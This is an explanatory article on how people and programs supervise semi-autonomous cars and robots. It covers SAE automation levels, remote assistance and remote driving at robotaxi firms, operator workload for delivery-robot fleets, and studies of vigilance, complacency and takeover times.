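# Human and Automated Safety Supervisors for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles and Robots

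## What does it mean to supervise a machine that controls itself?

A semi-autonomous vehicle or robot controls its own motion for long stretches while a supervisor checks what it does and steps in when it errs. Cars that drive hands-free on motorways work this way, as do many delivery robots and underwater vehicles. The supervisor is usually a person, such as the car's driver or a remote operator, but it can also be a program.

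Researchers have studied the human side of this arrangement since the 1970s under the name "supervisory control". Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines it as the human activity of "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes" in systems that otherwise run automatically. The arrangement appeals to engineers because it is hard to build a robot that handles every combination of circumstances. They can instead build one that handles the common ones, leave the rest to a person, and automate more of them over time. Supervisory control also suits distant machines, because the robot makes fast corrections on the spot and a slow radio link delays only the operator's instructions.

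The word "semi-autonomous" has no settled meaning. Journalists often apply it to cars that still need a fully attentive driver, as the Texas television station KSAT did in *NTSB says 'overreliance' of a semi-autonomous vehicle caused 2024 deadly crash* (2026), a story about a hands-free Ford. Roboticists use finer categories, such as the manual, traded, shared and autonomous control described in *Introduction to AI Robotics* (Murphy, 2019). Under traded control the person and the machine take turns, and under shared control both act on the motion at once. From here on, semi-autonomous control means the range between manual and autonomous, where the machine does the controlling on a sustained basis and another party keeps the authority to correct, replace or stop it.

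### The control loop and the place outside it

Every machine that controls its own motion runs a loop in which it senses, decides and acts. In a car that is driving itself, cameras and radar measure the lane and the gap ahead, software picks a steering angle and a speed, and motors and brakes apply them. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats many times a second. The nominal controller is the person or system that runs this loop from moment to moment, which in an ordinary car is the driver.

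The supervisor sits outside the control loop. It needs to monitor both the road and the loop's behavior, because the fault may lie in either. Most of the time it does not intervene, but it is a supervisor because it has independent access to the brakes or steering and can use it to override the nominal controller.

Car safety engineering grew up with no such outside position. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, trace the older assumption: the driver is part of the control loop, and therefore always knows what is going on. The assumption even has a place in the arithmetic. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems, treats risk as a function of three quantities:

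R = F(f, C, S)

Here f is how often a hazardous event occurs, S is how severe the harm would be, and C is controllability, meaning the ability of the people in danger to react correctly and in time. A manufacturer can therefore give a hazard a lower risk rating if an alert driver could prevent the harm. When automation is driving, controllability may get worse even if the brakes and electronics are unchanged, because the driver may be slower to notice the hazard and take over.

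Merat (2019) drew on meetings of researchers and manufacturers from Europe, North America and Japan to propose terms for the driver's new role. The terms depend on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and how closely the driver monitors the situation. A driver who steers and monitors is "in the loop". A driver who monitors without steering is "on the loop", which is where a human supervisor should be. A driver who has stopped monitoring is "out of the loop", even if the owner's manual requires monitoring.

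### Four steps of supervision

Supervision sounds like a single act, but an intervention takes four steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Judge whether it calls for action.
3. Choose the action.
4. Carry it out in time.

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set gap to the car in front, may let that gap shrink in a bend. The driver then has to notice the gap closing, judge whether the system will soon correct itself or has lost track of the car ahead, choose between braking and steering, and act in time to avoid a collision.

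Judging is the difficult step. A supervisor who acts on every oddity will often override a controller that was coping, which is a false alarm, while one who waits for certainty will sometimes respond too late to a real danger, which is a miss. All four steps share the same limited time, so the longer the supervisor hesitates, the less time is left for braking.

Different parties can carry out different steps. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides tasks in general into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting, so that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. It also warns that automation changes human work and does not simply remove some of it. Supervision can be divided in a similar way. Some cars park themselves while the owner stands outside holding down a button on the key fob.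 If a dog runs into the car's path, the owner lets go and the car stops. The owner notices the dog, judges the danger and releases the button, but the manufacturer chose years earlier how the car would respond.

The division of work between machine and human worked less well in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident. An empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus and sent a human agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The automation had detected the uncertainty and stopped the car, and the agent, who only had to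 judge whether the signals were active, judged wrongly.

### Who must notice, and who must respond?

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual vocabulary for dividing these duties in cars. SAE, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full, on any road a typical driver could manage). Supervision is in question at Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who must notice a failure and who must respond to it.

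An operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed a system to operate in, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day. It can be very narrow. SAE's examples include a vehicle that runs only on one military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to when the trip cannot or should not continue.

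| Level | Who must notice a failure? | Who must respond? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver | The driver, at once |
| 3, conditional automation | The automation, which then alerts the person; the person must also react to obvious vehicle faults | The person, within the time the alert allows |
| 4, high automation | The automation | The automation, by reaching a minimal risk condition |

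At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the driver does everything else, including detecting hazards, as NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* says of Ford's BlueCruise. Taking one's hands off the wheel does not change the level. A Level 2 system cannot recognise some objects and events at all, so the driver has to catch them. SAE International requires Level 3 and Level 4 systems to enforce the limits of their operational design domain and to refuse to run outside it, but does not require this at Level 2. The driver may therefore also have to notice that the car is on a type of road its automation was not designed for.

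Level 3 distinguishes monitoring from being receptive. Just as people can hear a telephone ring without monitoring it, the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car may stop watching the road but must respond to a request to intervene. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, allows ten seconds. The person must also react to faults that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre pulling the car to one side.

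At Level 4, the car no longer relies on a person for safety. While the system is running, someone in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. If a part fails or the car is about to leave its operational design domain, the automation has to handle it, for example by switching on the hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder, parking and calling for help. Sometimes the best available minimal risk condition is a stop in the lane of travel, which is stable but still risky on a fast road.

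These levels describe who the manufacturer intends to perform each duty, not whether that person is actually performing it or is fit to. By SAE International's definitions, a driver who ignores the road at Level 2 still has the role of driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for taking over.

### Warnings, supervisors and ordinary driving

A forward collision warning does less than a supervisor. It detects a hazard, sounds an alert at some threshold, and leaves the driver to choose and carry out a response. If the driver is slow or decides the alert is a nuisance, the system does nothing more.

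Automatic emergency braking goes through all four steps. It detects an obstacle, computes that a collision is close, selects braking and applies the brakes, with or without the driver's agreement. It then returns control to the driver. Its intervention is brief, unlike that of a nominal controller such as adaptive cruise control, which also brakes for slower traffic but does so continuously, as part of ordinary driving, and doesn't correct anyone else's decisions.

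SAE International leaves emergency braking out of its levels because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. It also reserves the verb "supervise" for human drivers using Level 1 or Level 2 features. Control engineers use the word more broadly, to include programs that restrict what another controller may do, and this use fits the four steps better. In this broader sense, an emergency braking system supervises the driver, just as a driver supervises the car during hands-free cruising.

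In a single car, a person can supervise the driving automation while another automated system supervises the person. Many hands-free cars have a driver monitoring system, which uses a camera or other sensor to check whether the human supervisor is paying attention. Some Level 2 cars brake to a stop if the driver gives no sign of still supervising.

For Levels 3 to 5, SAE treats emergency braking as part of the automated driving system, because a system responsible for all of the driving is also responsible for avoiding crashes. This is a reasonable way to assign duties, but it leaves largely open whether the braking function is an independent check. Independence is important because an emergency brake that gets its picture of the road from the same software that steers the car will miss any object that software misses.

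### A stopped vehicle ahead

We can compare the different supervisors using one example. A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h, or about 45 mph) with its automation engaged, and another vehicle is stopped ahead in the same lane. The automation has not recognised the stopped vehicle, so the car neither slows down nor gives an alert.

In February 2024, a Ford running in hands-free mode on an interstate in San Antonio struck a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. NTSB investigators found that neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact, although a car ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

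Suppose first that the car in the example is at Level 2. The driver alone has to see the stopped vehicle, realise that the car is not going to brake for it, decide whether to brake or swerve, and do it. Realising that the car will not brake is the hard part, because the only sign of the failure is that the car has not started to slow down, and people are poor at watching for failures that almost never happen. The car travels another 20 metres for each second the driver takes to realise it.

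At Level 3, the person has no duty to watch the road and waits for a request to take over. If the system fails to recognise an obstacle, it will not issue that request, because it can only do so when it detects a problem. The person will not feel anything unusual either, as they would if a tyre burst. Responsibility for noticing the obstacle therefore rests entirely with the automation that missed it. UN Regulation No. 157 confirms this duty by requiring the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed up to its maximum. A Level 4 car can miss an obstacle in the same way, and it has no one on call to take over.

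A remote assistant, who advises the car while it drives itself, learns only about situations the car flags. The car has flagged nothing, so the assistant doesn't know there is a problem. A remote driver, who controls the car's motion directly, could brake if they were already watching the video feed and the connection was fast enough.

A warning system with its own working sensor could detect the stopped vehicle and sound an alarm. The driver would then have to look up, make sense of the alarm, pick a response and brake, all in whatever distance remained.

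A model-based supervisor is a program that uses an explicit model of the car and its surroundings to predict whether the present course leads to danger. From the distance to the obstacle and both vehicles' speeds, it would calculate whether the car could still stop if it carried on a moment longer, and it would brake fully before it was too late to stop. Unlike a human supervisor, it does not get bored or need time to turn its attention back to the road. But it depends on a sensor having detected the obstacle, and on someone having decided in advance that full braking is the right response. That may be a poor choice if a lorry is close behind or the next lane is clear.

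A program can be good at acting in time but fail to notice a problem, while a person who could understand the scene at a glance may not be looking. Replacing the human supervisor therefore involves several decisions. For each kind of machine and each place it works, designers have to decide which of the four steps a person should keep: noticing, judging, choosing or acting.

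## What supervisory jobs do people do in vehicles and robots today?

Companies use people as supervisors in six main ways. The jobs differ in how much of the noticing, judging, choosing and acting the person does. They also differ in what the person can see, how long they have to respond and how many machines they supervise.

| Job | What the person sees | When they must act | Time they have | Machines |
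|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | The road | Whenever the car errs, often with no alert | Sometimes only a second or two | 1 |
| Level 3 driver | Anything they like, until an alert | When the car asks, or a fault is obvious | About 10 seconds | 1 |
| Safety driver in a test vehicle | The road | Whenever the test software errs | Sometimes only a second or two | 1 |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and a question from the vehicle | When a vehicle asks | Seconds or longer, while the vehicle waits or drives itself | Any in the fleet, one request at a time |
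| Remote driver | Delayed video | When a vehicle cannot get itself out of trouble | Continuous control, starting at or near a standstill | 1 at a time |
| Delivery robot operator | Images from a robot that needs help | When a robot asks | Often minutes, with the robot standing still | 20 or more |

### Supervising from inside the car

Level 2 drivers are by far the most numerous of these supervisors, since anyone who buys a car with the feature and turns it on becomes one. Early Level 2 systems kept the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead on motorways, but Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, now attempts whole trips through cities. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a trip in which the driver enters a destination and starts the system, which then steers, brakes, chooses lanes and crosses junctions all the way there.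 The driver still has to watch and step in when needed, as with any Level 2 system. Other carmakers plan to sell similar systems, which the industry has started to call "L2++". The label isn't in SAE's taxonomy and doesn't change the driver's duties.

City streets make those duties harder. Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h towards a red light 50 metres away and has not started to slow down. It will reach the light in just over three and a half seconds, and it needs roughly 14 metres to stop even with hard braking. That leaves the driver about two and a half seconds to decide whether the car is braking late or has missed the light, and to get a foot on the pedal. The car will handle nearly all the lights and crossings on the trip correctly, so the driver has to make this judgement repeatedly but will rarely need to act on it.

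A Level 3 driver has an easier job until the car signals a takeover request. The UN regulation then allows ten seconds for a response, during which a car travelling at 72 km/h covers 200 metres. The driver starts with little idea of the surrounding traffic, and so spends much of that time working out the reason for the request and where the other vehicles are.

Companies that develop driverless vehicles hire safety drivers, who sit at the wheel of a test car and correct its mistakes. The work resembles a Level 2 driver's, except that the company is still developing the software and intends it to eventually run with nobody in the seat. California requires manufacturers to test with safety drivers for 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They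 must then cover the same distance without a safety driver before they can apply to run a commercial service.

The monitor sometimes sits in the passenger seat instead of behind the wheel. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that the safety driver rode there when Tesla launched its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, and that remote staff could also watch the cars and potentially intervene. Someone in that seat has much the same view of the road as a driver but can't reach the pedals, so they may notice a danger just as early and still have fewer ways to respond.

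### Advising from a distance

When a car with nobody on board to help it reaches a situation that its software cannot interpret, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The public knew little about this work until US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked who their remote staff were, what they could do and how often they intervened. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), says that none of the companies disclosed how often people intervene.

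Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can advise a truck but cannot steer or brake it. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck should make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Motional's reply gives the example of a robotaxi that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area and stops. The car sends a human agent its view of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it detects no danger. The agent's job is mostly to judge the situation and choose what the car should do.

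Waymo's agents likewise wait for requests and do not watch cars for signs of trouble. Their tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and each usually takes seconds. Waymo stressed in its reply that its cars can refuse advice. In one case, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. All seven companies gave similar assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. These assurances are more convincing when the danger is an obstacle the car can detect than when the advice answers a question the car could not resolve itself.

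Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of them work in the Philippines. No agent watches 43 cars at once, so the amount of driving each agent supports is a more useful measure. Waymo's cars cover about four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour that an agent is on duty.

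Even from this, we can infer little about how often the cars need help. If each request took 30 seconds and agents were busy half the time, the cars would request help about once every six miles. If agents were busy only 5% of the time, it would be closer to once every 60 miles.

Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would mislead, because its cars request help even when they could confidently proceed, and they usually resolve the question before an agent replies. That is a fair objection, but Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would avoid the problem, and Waymo withheld it as confidential too. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The reasons for its remote interactions have therefore changed, but these percentages don't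 show whether the interactions have become less frequent.

Working conditions vary widely. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for public transport, gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo agents who feel tired can log out, and the system passes new requests to someone else.

### Delay and remote driving

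Images take time to travel from the vehicle to the person, and so does the reply. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected what the companies were willing to disclose about this delay. The figures below are one-way delays in milliseconds.

| Company | One-way delay | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140; 500 at worst | No |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool |
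| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Motional | 300 from car to person, 80 back | No |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | No |
| Aurora | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |

Markey's office sees a safety risk in this spread and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time, and 10 metres in half a second, so a remote driver would be steering with an outdated view of the car's position.

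According to the report, by contrast, no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Waymo's agents take seconds to reply, so an extra 100 milliseconds of network delay makes the information they work from only slightly older. A pedestrian can step into the car's path during those seconds no matter how fast the connection is, and the car has to respond on its own.

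Markey's other complaint about Waymo's overseas staff, that they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one, seems more relevant to giving advice. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules. Agents in America can also give wrong answers, as did the one in Michigan who misread the school bus in Austin.

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that told Markey it lets staff drive remotely. It describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then enforces a limit of 10 mph. This low limit makes up for much of the communication delay. If the delay were 300 milliseconds each way and the operator took a second to react, a car at 10 mph would travel about 7 metres before it began to brake, compared with 32 metres at 20 metres per second (about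 45 mph).

The line between advising and driving is less clear than the companies' statements suggest. Tesla's assistants can send a command that moves a car a short distance forwards or backwards. Waymo says it has never used remote drivers, but it has built a tool that a US agent could use to move a stopped car off a fast road and onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

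### One operator for twenty robots

Delivery robots are slow and can often stop on the pavement without much danger, so one person can look after more of them. Woowa Brothers, which operates the Korean delivery app Baemin, runs more than 20 robots around a shop in Seoul's Gangnam district. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports the company's own figures. The robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. One remote operator can oversee more than 20 of them, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025, and interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level.

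Measuring by distance understates how much help robots need, because a stuck robot doesn't cover any. The 99.2% is also a share of distance, not of journeys as the headline suggests. If a typical intervention moves the robot 20 metres, the remaining 0.8% would amount to one intervention every 2.5 km. That is the radius of the delivery area, so many round trips could include an intervention.

Operators used to watch every robot continuously. Now the monitoring system gives them a task only when a robot needs help. This changes the job as much as the number of robots per operator does, because the automation now detects problems instead of the operator. An operator cycling through 20 video feeds could watch each one for only three seconds a minute.

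A simple formula estimates the workload of an operator who responds to requests. If N robots each need help λ times an hour, and each request takes m minutes, the operator is busy for this fraction of the time:

Nλm / 60

Here m must include the time the operator spends working out where the robot is and what has gone wrong. The Seoul robots travel about 7,000 km a month and run 14 hours a day. Under the 20-metre assumption, they would need help about 2,800 times a month, or six to seven times an hour across the fleet. For 20 robots, λ is about one-third. If each request takes three minutes, the operator is busy for 20 × 1/3 × 3 / 60, or one-third of the time.

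The formula may also explain the new ratio. If λ falls to one-eighth, N can rise eightfold with no change in workload, so an operator who supervised two or three robots could supervise 16 to 24. The match is only approximate, because Woowa counts interventions per delivery, not per hour.

Many robots in a fleet of 20 are also stationary at any given time. The fleet covers 7,000 km a month, or about 17 km per hour of service. At a walking pace of 5 km/h, that means three or four robots are moving at once on average. An operator with 20 robots in constant motion would have a much harder job.

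Other companies also report progress in relative terms. Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 robots in US cities, cut supervisor interventions by a third in the early rollout of new navigation software, according to *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026). A fall in λ helps the operator, but outsiders cannot tell how close a company is to the limit without knowing both the starting value of λ and the value of m.

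### When every robot asks at once

Robots will sometimes have to wait even if their operator is busy only a third of the time, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Nearly a third of them will come while the operator is dealing with another robot. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes varies randomly around three minutes, queueing theory gives an average wait of just over a minute for one operator with 20 robots. The wait rises to about four and a half minutes with 40 robots and about 16 minutes with 60, the number at which the formula gives a workload of 100%.

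Sharing operators solves most of this problem. If ten operators share 200 robots, each has the same workload as before, but someone is almost always free, so fewer than one request in a hundred has to wait. Waymo's pool of agents has this advantage.

Sharing operators does not help when the requests have a common cause. The calculations so far assume that robots get into trouble independently. In a power cut, traffic lights go out across a whole district, and every robot may stop at its next crossing and ask for help. With 20 robots per operator and three minutes per request, the last robot waits 57 minutes, whether one operator covers 20 robots or ten operators share 200. Waymo's robotaxis sent a surge of such requests during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

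A monthly average can almost completely hide such an hour. Suppose each of the 20 robots needs help six times during a one-hour power cut. The formula gives 20 × 6 × 3 / 60 = 6, so one person faces the work of six. But the Seoul robots run for about 420 hours a month, so that hour would raise their average request rate by only about 4%. A company that based its staffing on the monthly average would see no reason to change the number of staff.

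How much this matters depends on what the machine does while it waits. A delivery robot can stand on the pavement while the food gets cold, but a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane may block an ambulance. In its reply to Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers requests to another centre. These measures suit demand that builds up gradually, but cars already on the road during a power cut still need their requests answered.

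### Rules for remote staff

On March 31, following his inquiry, Markey (2026) urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also promised a bill covering where operators work, their qualifications, network delay and reporting. Donnelly's blog post *remote assistance operators* describes proposed legislation that would also limit how many vehicles one operator can oversee.

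California adopted its own rules on April 28, and they distinguish remote advising from remote driving. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the state had planned to require a dedicated permit for both jobs. The final version requires one only for remote drivers, while remote assistants need a valid driver's licence. A company whose staff can remotely nudge a car along therefore has a practical interest in whether that counts as driving or assistance.

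A bill in Washington, DC, revised in November but not yet law, would let the city's regulator set ratios of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require them to hold a driver's licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*).

A fixed ratio limits the average workload, but a company could comply with it and still leave its fleet stranded in a power cut. A response deadline is harder to meet if a company staffs for average demand, because the deadline also applies in the worst hour. California requires companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV. Companies must also direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, and report vehicles that become immobilised. The 30-second deadline covers calls such as a firefighter asking for a robotaxi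 to be moved, but not requests sent by the robotaxis.

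## Why are people bad at watching automation that nearly always works?

Level 2 drivers and safety drivers in test cars both watch for failures that almost never happen. Their attention can lapse for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. A break helps someone who is worn out by watching, but it does little for someone who has learned from experience that the car always brakes in time.

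### Boredom, trust and lost practice

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the effect of prolonged watching in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully search for submarines. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank clock face once a second for two hours. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when it did. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour, although the jumps were no harder to see. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

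Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has nearly always worked. It depends more on what people have learned about the machine than on how long they have been watching it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic demonstration of complacency in 1993, using a simplified flight simulator. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught far fewer of the missed faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. The problem largely disappeared when watching the gauges was their only job.

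Complacency is therefore partly a sensible way to divide attention. Someone with three tasks, one of which seems to need no attention, will focus on the other two. For example, one Tesla owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* sometimes forgot to nudge the steering wheel while on the phone or listening to music, until the car beeped and switched the automation off.

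For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed 12 people using Tesla's Autopilot on English roads for about 40 minutes each. The researchers reminded the drivers that they were always responsible for safety. Eleven of the 12 still took their hands off the wheel at least once for more than a minute, the time that version of the software waited before showing a warning. This is weaker evidence of complacency than it sounds, because a driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road. The videos showed only three cases of drivers doing something unrelated to driving, such as drinking coffee.

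Third, people understand a situation less well when they are not acting on it. Endsley and Kiris showed this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, did varying amounts of the work. When the program failed, people who had relied on it most took longer to decide for themselves and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Endsley and Kiris called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem and attributed it mainly to the shift from working out answers to passively receiving them.

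Drivers can lose track of whether the automation is on, as well as of the road. Four of the 12 drivers whom Banks and colleagues filmed at some point misjudged whether Autopilot was on. One wanted to see whether the car would take an exit by itself, and held both hands near the wheel in case it did not. A small touch on the wheel had already switched Autopilot off, so nobody was steering. The driver eventually took hold of the wheel and told the researchers, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it".

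Operators who are out of the loop for months or years may also lose skill, which an hour-long experiment cannot show. This problem is central to Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay about industrial plants that researchers now apply to almost every automated machine. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. People still have to monitor the system, which they do badly, and take over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than usual even though automation has given them less practice.

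She also pointed out that a person often cannot check the automation's decisions as it makes them. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more information than an operator can, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Similarly, a driver watching a car approach a junction cannot see whether the software has detected the cyclist on the left, and has to infer it from whether the car slows down.

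### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

Drivers supervising automation can fail even when they are looking straight at the danger, as three experiments on a Swedish test track show. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiments, which tested how 106 drivers responded to an obstacle after 30 minutes of highly reliable automation. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later used video of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments to work out what each had done and when.

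The drivers sat in a Volvo that followed a robot-controlled car along a rural road at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat helped to simulate the automation, a method called Wizard of Oz. The researchers told the drivers to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, and said they would have to handle, for example, objects in the lane. Sixty of the 76 drivers learned this in classroom training, and the other 16 from written instructions. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often received a reminder.

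After half an hour, the Volvo came over a crest and an object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car, appeared in the lane about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car then hid the object until the Volvo was about three seconds, or 60 metres, away from it, when the lead car suddenly changed lanes. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. To stop in time, the driver had to start braking hard within about 1.7 seconds, although steering round the object left a little longer.

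Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. The reminders had kept drivers watching the road, and all but one of the 76 looked at it continuously for the last two seconds. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked. All 55 who avoided the object steered, and six of them also braked.

In terms of the four steps of supervision, these drivers noticed the object but did not judge in time that they had to act. Of those who crashed, 95% reported afterwards that they had expected the automation to deal with it. Someone driving manually would know to brake for a stopped car ahead, but a driver who has just watched the automation handle everything for half an hour may wait a moment to see whether it brakes. If only three seconds are available, a one-second wait uses up a third of them.

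The timing supports this explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues compared 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the object with 26 who reported low trust. Both groups first showed surprise at about the same point, between seven and eight seconds before reaching the object. But the typical low-trust driver started steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at that speed. All 21 drivers who crashed had reported high trust.

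That result needs some caution because drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just hit a dummy car may explain the crash by overstating how much they had trusted the automation. Trust also can't be the whole explanation, since 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Inattention probably contributed too. About 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half-hour, even though they were looking at it when they needed to react.

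The experiments also tested a common safeguard, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Thirty drivers had to follow this rule and were reminded if they let go for five seconds. Nine of them crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 drivers without the rule (26%). Drivers with their hands on the wheel did not steer any earlier, and the position of drivers' hands rarely delayed their response to an obstacle straight ahead. These groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and holding the wheel might help more if the car suddenly steered the wrong way.

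Participants may have been less cautious on the test track than they would be on a real road. There was no other traffic, and they knew they were in an experiment with a staff member sitting behind them, so they may have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything. Still, the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio shows that drivers on real roads can also fail to respond to a stationary car.

### What a takeover request changes

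Some of the same researchers repeated the scenario in *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), this time with automation that drivers did not have to supervise. Two groups could read or use a phone until the car signalled them to take over. The signal came 18 seconds before the car reached the dummy car for one group and 9 seconds before for the other, in both cases well before the lead car changed lanes. A third group steered throughout while adaptive cruise control managed the car's speed. None of the 48 drivers crashed.

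Surprisingly, drivers who were allowed to ignore the road did better than those told to watch it. The request to take over explains most of the difference because it removed any doubt about who was driving. Drivers had to press two buttons to switch the automation off, and a voice then told them, "Drive the car". They also had time to put down whatever they were holding before the lead car moved aside. Those who received the earlier request often started braking before the lead car moved.

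The 15 drivers in the cruise control group received no request and had the same three seconds as the drivers in the earlier experiments, yet they all avoided the dummy car. If their true crash rate had been 28%, there would have been less than a 1% chance of this happening. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were different people, all of them Volvo employees. But it suggests that drivers who still have to steer feel more clearly responsible for avoiding obstacles. Victor and colleagues similarly conclude that automation should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver leads and the car assists.

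The takeover requests came in time because the researchers knew where the dummy car was. A real car that fails to detect an obstacle, like the Level 3 car in the earlier example, sends no request, and a person reading a magazine has even less chance of avoiding a crash than the drivers who watched and waited.

Take-over requests also seem to work outside test tracks. Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues found in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* that every participant switched the automation off within 10 seconds. The UN regulation for Level 3 lane keeping also allows 10 seconds, so the slowest drivers may have had little time to spare. Drivers' responses were more closely linked to where they were looking when the request came than to how many requests they had already had.

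*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that drivers looked at the road less than they would in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after a request to take over. A car's computer can therefore record a takeover several seconds before the driver is watching the traffic normally.

### How long does it take to take over?

Takeover time is the time from a takeover request or critical event to the person's first control action. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and found an average of 2.72 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the speed of the car in the earlier stopped-vehicle example, the car would travel 54 metres in that time and then need roughly another 29 metres to stop under hard braking.

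The averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. This describes how much the averages differed from each other, not how much individual drivers differed, which matters more for safety. By comparing conditions within the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues estimated what makes takeovers faster or slower:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
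|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard or limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Looking at something that is not handheld | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
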